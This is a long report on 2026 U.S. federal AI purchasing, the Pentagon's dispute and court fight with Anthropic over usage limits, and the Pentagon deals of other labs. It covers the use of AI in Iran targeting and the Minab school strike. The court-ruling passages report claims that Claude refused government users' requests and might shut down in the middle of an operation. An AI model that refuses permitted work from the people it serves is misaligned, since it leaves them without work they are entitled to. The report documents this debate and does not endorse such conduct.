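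### What happened when the offers expired

Agencies still paid less than full commercial prices when the first offers ran out, but by late 2026 two of the main suppliers were charging for use. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on October 1, 2026 and runs for 27 months. It has no platform fee or minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can also use it.

Anthropic's OneGov offer originally ran to August 10, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. Early that year, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and GSA then removed Claude from its purchasing program. A federal court in California later blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, and by September the offer was available again. That month Anthropic extended it to October 31, as Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. She gave the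 price as $1 per user, whereas GSA's original terms were $1 per agency. At $1 per user, an agency of 50,000 people would pay $50,000, still far less than a commercial bill.

On October 27 Anthropic replaced the offer with a 40% discount on tokens, which lasts until January 2029 and has no minimum purchase. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, despite the ban, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic did not publish the numbers behind these multiples, so the growth may have started from a low base. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's strategy of low-priced access was working, at least outside the Pentagon.

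Google has kept its flat price for now. It extended the 47-cent offer in September and again in November, this time to February 28, 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. xAI's offer runs until March 2027. GSA's price list of November 25 does not include Llama. GSA has also begun charging agencies for USAi, its previously free platform for testing and using different companies' models.

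Under the new pricing, an agency doesn't pay for employees who never log in, as it would with a per-employee fee. But the bills are hard to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cited the research firm Gartner, which blamed suppliers for not being open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and check their consumption regularly.

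### The dispute over "any lawful" use

While agencies were using the cheap offers, GSA was drafting a standard clause for its AI contracts. The first version, released in March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose." It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies, as the law firm Baker Botts explained. Anthropic, for example, could no longer have relied on its usage policy to forbid an agency from using Claude for lawful domestic surveillance.

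The government had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to give the Pentagon similar terms. GSA was proposing to extend the Pentagon's demand to purchases by civilian agencies, where far fewer tasks involve weapons or intelligence but some involve policing and immigration.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA removed the lawful-purpose license from its June draft, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The final clause took effect on October 19. It still overrides any supplier policies or terms of service that conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But without the broad license, an ordinary limit on use is much less likely to conflict with the clause, so a lab selling to a civilian agency can probably keep its restrictions.

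GSA also dropped most of the language it had taken from the "woke" AI order. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. They must also report any significant increase in bias or weakening of safeguards within seven days, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The reporting requirement could help agencies notice when an update makes a model less safe, which a one-time review before purchase would miss.

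The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content." *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what the phrase meant and feared officials could use it to reject companies whose models gave answers they disliked. The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time, which makes her concern more serious. Under the new usage-based deals, an agency that suspended a model would owe the lab nothing for the months after the suspension.

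## The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over limits on use, 2025–2026

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything legal. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

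### How the terms narrowed to two limits

Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but left its other bans in place, including one on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. These were large steps because using Claude to choose whose emails to intercept, or to break into the server that stores them, helps the government spy on new people, whereas summarizing intercepted emails uses material it already holds.

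The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not establish when Anthropic dropped each restriction. Anthropic may have loosened some of them as a concession, since it agreed to remove most of its limits after the Pentagon asked it to remove all of them. The Pentagon had contracts with three other labs by then, which gave Anthropic a reason to compromise. But the pressure came from a customer, and nothing in the court's findings suggests that Anthropic was trying to beat another lab.

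The two surviving limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, had always been part of the Pentagon's terms. In lethal autonomous warfare, Claude would identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike without human involvement. A ban on this would still let Claude suggest targets to an officer who made the decision. Mass surveillance is harder to define. It clearly includes monitoring every phone in the country but not searching one suspect's records, and people could argue either way about files on 5,000 protesters.

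### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began with a plan to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

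On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now contradict his published order and encourage other labs to ask for the same.

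The word "lawful" limits the Pentagon less than it might seem. Biden's 2024 framework had left autonomous weapons to a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The department's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether a use was legal, and a court might never review a classified program. But the clause would have let the government, not its supplier, decide whether to build autonomous weapons or watch Americans, without requiring it to do either.

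The argument soon became public. News reports in January and February described both positions and quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei published his essay on the dangers of powerful AI in January and discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons with the New York Times on February 12. In their emails, he and Michael complained about the "noise."

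### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued mainly that Anthropic's unelected executives should not decide military questions. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and commanders answer to both. In his view, a supplier whose contract forbids something the law allows has in effect overruled the government. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

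Michael was also worried about relying on a supplier that might refuse. He told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as an offer of flexibility, but military planners would not want to wait for a vendor's answer while a missile is in flight.

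Michael's worry grew after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. In a March 2 memo, he wrote that Anthropic had questioned a use that its existing terms clearly permitted. Commanders might wonder whether a company that could object to one operation would object to others. Before the Pentagon designated the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection, and the court found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation.

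Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have fully settled these worries. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, so the model might still have refused an order. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, argued that Hegseth and Trump had acted unlawfully but accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a threat, because any supplier can refuse to sell a product for a particular purpose. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and praised its product. The court found no record that anyone in the department had called the company a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

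### Anthropic's case

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He opposed using Claude for autonomous warfare mainly because the model wasn't reliable enough. In a January 15 email, he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave," including how they fail, and not from a wish to second-guess military expertise. If no person checked its decisions to fire, a model that identified targets correctly 99% of the time would hit the wrong people or things in about ten of every 1,000 strikes.

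The Pentagon could reply that it tests models before using them, so its own experts would find that Claude was unfit for the job. If so, the ban would make little difference to the Pentagon. But testers can miss rare failures, and a commander who was losing a battle might use the model anyway. Anthropic's reason for the ban would also weaken as its models improved, so the ban could reasonably have been temporary.

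Amodei argued, as he had in his January essay, that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Officials can legally gather far more information than they have staff to read, and a model could turn that information into a detailed file on almost anyone. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Michael could fairly answer that fixing an outdated law is Congress's job. But Anthropic's limit would not have stopped the government from doing anything Congress allowed, since the Pentagon could have used another company's model. The limit was therefore less of a threat to the Pentagon than Hegseth suggested, and it protected the public less than Anthropic might have hoped.

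Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." A critic might call this the ideology that Hegseth complained about. But Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is his best answer to the charge that he sought a veto, because a company that helps its customer leave isn't forcing the customer to accept its terms.

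### The meeting of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. Heck described the meeting in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

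At the end he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet national security needs, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

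These threats are hard to reconcile. To use the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic essential to national security, while the designation meant that its products were too dangerous to use. Nobody who expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would force the company to keep supplying it. The Pentagon could argue that a supplier is most dangerous when the customer can't do without it, but that would be a good reason to find a second supplier.

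Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, or was not yet safe and reliable enough, and wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### From the president's post to the formal designation

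At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during that time.

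A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements, and Amazon, a military contractor, from hosting Claude for its ordinary customers.

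Agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors working for the department.

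Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an "unacceptable national security threat." He may have seen the designation as leverage. Using leverage is normal in a negotiation, but the law allows a designation only when it is necessary to protect national security.

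### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 in California and Washington because Hegseth had used two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Congress passed Section 3252 after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported.

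Challenges under Section 4713 must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case.

| | Section 3252, before Judge Lin | Section 4713, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function," or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, except "extract data" is added and "otherwise subvert" becomes "otherwise manipulate" |
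| Notice to the supplier | Not required by this law | Required beforehand, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Other actions under review | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | None |

The wording at issue in Washington favored the Pentagon because it used "person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert." An American company with a Top Secret clearance is certainly a person, but calling it an adversary is a stretch. "Subvert" suggests working secretly against the system's owner, whereas a company could arguably "manipulate" a product's design openly by training it to refuse certain tasks.

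The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the designation before her. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to move quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military purchasing during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's order "a resounding victory for military readiness," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

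Anthropic contested the designation, but the Pentagon reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic then filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at hackers and covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. If it did, the secretary could designate any company he found difficult.

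She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent committees six identical letters without that explanation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because the steps were central to the designation and Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

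The speed of the process also weakened the Pentagon's case. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the justification by Monday. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but this was technically impossible, and government lawyers later dropped the claim. Meanwhile, the administration had begun discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which it would have been unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage.

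Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The post and the memo are strong evidence that Anthropic's public statements played a part in the decision, because officials wrote them while making it.

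She also found a due process violation, because the government barred Anthropic from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic could have used that chance to correct Michael's mistake about how Claude works, and the government had not shown an emergency that justified acting first.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. It argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, but it had earlier refused to agree to an order blocking that part of his post.

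Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk under Section 4713.

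The majority gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." And a dispute had recently arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

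This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic being malicious, because a commander may be just as badly off if Claude refuses an order on principle as if someone has sabotaged it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He had made a similar point when the judges heard arguments in May, saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

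On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly, explained its reasons and given it a fair chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao had doubted that the court could second-guess it.

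### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the laws they applied, because an open restriction might count as manipulation under one law but not as subversion under the other. The government relied on this difference after Lin's ruling, describing the two designations as "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

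The disagreement about the facts is harder to reconcile. Lin found nothing sinister in Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and she treated the question about the military operation as a single remark that led to nothing. The D.C. Circuit majority took past refusals and the dispute over the operation as signs that Claude might fail the Pentagon. Lin's account describes what Anthropic did more accurately, but the majority was asking whether Hegseth could reasonably worry about the future, which required much less evidence.

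The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reasons in the Washington case came largely from an under secretary's memo, evidently the one by Michael that Lin had read as proof of retaliation. The timing can't settle the question, because Amodei refused the contract term and publicly criticized it in the same statement. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which supports the majority's view that the refusal mattered most. But Michael also mentioned the press, which he would have had no reason to do if the refusal had been the only problem.

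The Pentagon can currently exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and military contractors can use it in their other business.

The Washington ruling could affect other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so another lab that fell out with the Pentagon could face the same treatment. Labs that want to keep their military business now have more reason to accept the government's terms without arguing.

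### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. The objection is serious because the list of dangers in Section 4713 begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of such a list, here "otherwise manipulate," as covering only things of the same kind.

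On November 20, with the full court still undecided on whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and even if the court agrees to rehear this one, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude unless the judges suspend the designation in the meantime.

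## The other labs' terms and the use of AI models in war, 2026

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google followed in April. Both accepted a version of the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused. On February 28 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and American planners used a targeting system that included Claude.

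### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon late on a Friday night. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, it contained the same two safety conditions for which the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published the next day is less clear about those conditions.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines." The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract itself first allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds qualifications.

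OpenAI also relied on technical protections. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. It kept full control of its safety stack, the classifiers and other safeguards around a model. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

These protections gave OpenAI more oversight than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and the monitor on that system could not block a request. OpenAI said it would be able to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. It did not explain who would see an alert about a secret operation, or whether a classifier could stop the operation or only record it.

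The cloud condition is also a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggested. The company argued that such weapons would need a model on the device, which is true of a drone that must keep choosing targets after the enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data center could pick a target and send the coordinates to a missile launcher without anyone approving the strike, and only the contract and the safety stack would prevent this.

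### Unlawful uses and lawful ones

A contract that bans unlawful surveillance mostly repeats the law. It still has some value because OpenAI could terminate the agreement over a breach without waiting for a court case. But its limits change whenever Congress amends the law or government lawyers reinterpret it. Anthropic wanted to ban surveillance even where the law permits it, and that kind of ban stays in place until the two sides renegotiate.

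Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location data on a million Americans from a commercial broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest. If the lawyers consider the purchase legal, a ban on unlawful use wouldn't stop the office, but Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would.

OpenAI's first published wording did not clearly rule out domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. On weapons, it barred the model from acting independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

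OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but cites it for testing requirements. The sentence on human control includes no date. Other parts of the contract may resolve this, but OpenAI published only an extract.

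On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance. The new language prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

| Proposed use | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 | Anthropic's two limits |
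|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping a million Americans' movements with purchased data | Allowed if lawful | Banned if deliberate | Banned |
| Monitoring one American under a court order | Allowed if lawful | Unclear | Allowed |
| Suggesting targets to an officer who decides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human involved | Banned where law or policy requires human control | No change | Banned |

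The amendment is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it mentions tracking people as well as mass surveillance. But it also includes the phrase "consistent with applicable laws," which the Pentagon could read as permission for any monitoring a court has approved.

The Pentagon had therefore given OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic on surveillance. It may have found this easier because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and described its limit as following from the law, so Hegseth didn't have to concede that a supplier could forbid something legal. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. On autonomous weapons, the limit in OpenAI's published contract remained much weaker than Anthropic's.

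OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Staff and customers object

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Some customers left ChatGPT for Claude.

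OpenAI also opposed the designation, so its employees did not contradict the company on that issue in the brief. Kalinowski criticized the deal more directly by resigning. The objections may have contributed to the March 2 amendment, only three days after the announcement, though OpenAI said it simply wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible."

### OpenAI's principles and oversight program

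On July 8 OpenAI published a fuller set of rules for government work, which also applies to its Pentagon contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company consulted staff from several teams and had David Kris, a national security expert, help run the process. OpenAI considered the new principles consistent with its three contractual restrictions.

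OpenAI's principles are looser than the February summary on autonomous weapons, in which it promised "no use" of its technology to direct them. OpenAI now requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, which "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must make informed decisions about when to deploy the system, what kind of target it may attack, where, and for how long. For example, the principles could allow a commander to send out a group of drones to destroy any tank they find in a ten-kilometer square over the next two hours, without anyone approving each strike.

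The principles don't rule out targeting, though systems that automate much of it require "heightened scrutiny." They also reject a general distinction between offense and defense, because the same operation can look like either depending on its purpose. OpenAI's leaders had relied on that distinction in December 2024, when they assured employees that the Anduril partnership covered only defensive systems.

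Other parts of the principles are stricter than a rule to obey the law. OpenAI will not support using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people within a country and disadvantage them on that basis. It also won't support systems that automatically decide whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest. OpenAI warns that a human reviewer may defer to a model or lack the time to check it, so having a person formally in charge is not enough.

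OpenAI compares its method to common law, in which past decisions guide later ones. But it promises to share those decisions only within the company, subject to secrecy rules, so outsiders won't know which targeting projects passed the review.

In August OpenAI offered to help public bodies do some of the checking. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. The company also planned to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine a model's inputs and outputs and how they affected a decision. An inspector investigating a wrongful detention could use such a tool to find out whether an official had copied a model's false statement.

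OpenAI would not control or see the evidence, which makes the offer easier for a secretive agency to accept. But the sum is small, and part of it pays for OpenAI's own services. The reviewers also need agencies to keep records and hand them over, which a supplier has no legal power to require. OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI.

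### What Google and xAI accepted

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to allow Gemini's use on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The full terms are secret. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source who said both sides had agreed that the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." The source added that the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses them.

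If this account is right, Google's contract states what the Pentagon should do but gives Google very little power to enforce it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios, whereas OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. Google's terms are therefore more permissive than OpenAI's, even though both contracts allow all lawful uses.

Google still turned down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled software for drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. This is evidence that the internal committees Demis Hassabis had praised a year earlier could refuse a project. But the decision only limited what Google would build, and the April contract lets the Pentagon decide how to use Gemini.

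The Information reported the contract hours after Google employees published their open letter against such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to similar terms. By then, any company considering a refusal had seen what happened to Anthropic.

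Less is known about xAI's contract than about Grok's value to the Pentagon. In June the Justice Department tried to stop a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, over gas turbines powering an xAI data center. Gizmodo quotes a government memo describing Grok as one of three models able to support "mission-critical operations across Secret and Top-Secret classified networks." The memo contains nothing about limits on those operations.

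### Claude inside Maven

Project Maven, which Google left after its staff protested in 2018, has grown into the Pentagon's main software for choosing and striking targets. Palantir builds that software, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

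Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen. An officer can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. During exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit of about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Language models came to Maven later and let analysts question the system in ordinary English, search uploaded documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections. Until 2026, Claude was the model used for this on classified networks, through Palantir's AI Platform. An anonymous NGA official estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no method for the estimate.

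Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on. Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model, and Claude reportedly helped its other parts work together without directly recommending targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents.

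The narrower account is more convincing because it identifies a task that language models do well and explains how Maven worked without a language model. Claude's part can still be important under this account, since an officer may decide what to attack based largely on a summary.

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day. Nobody has published how many of the targets struck were proposed by Maven, or how many of its proposals officers rejected.

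The government has also credited Grok. In a sworn statement for the turbine case, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Grok was in use within Maven. According to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), he said Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Justice Department lawyers attributed those strikes to Grok itself, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That attribution is doubtful if they meant the war's first four days, when Claude was the language model known to be in use within Maven. The lawyers were also arguing that a lawsuit challenging xAI's power supply endangered national security.

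### From document review to targeting

When Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership in 2024, they described using Claude to find patterns in data, review documents and help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations. Claude appears to have done all three in Iran. The announcement was accurate about the tasks but gave readers little idea that officials would use the results to plan a bombing campaign.

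The change is clearer in Anthropic's rules. Its June 2024 exceptions allowed intelligence analysis but kept a ban on "battlefield management applications." Palantir's documents list "battlespace management" and "target management" among Maven's basic functions. By 2026 only two of Anthropic's limits remained for the Pentagon, and neither prohibited these functions, because officers still selected the targets.

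Claude may also have helped plan the US raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael said that Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of its AI after the raid. The question evidently made him doubt Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. It also suggests that Anthropic did not know how its model had been used.

The Pentagon now also uses AI for the kind of office work that OpenAI described in 2024. GenAI.mil, its website for unclassified AI use, had 1.7 million users by September, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Far more military staff probably use language models for paperwork than for anything close to combat.

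### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Other reports give death tolls of up to 175. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

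The building had once belonged to an adjacent base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American targeting records still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder.

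Three sources told CNN that officials, for "expediency," also disregarded more general alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

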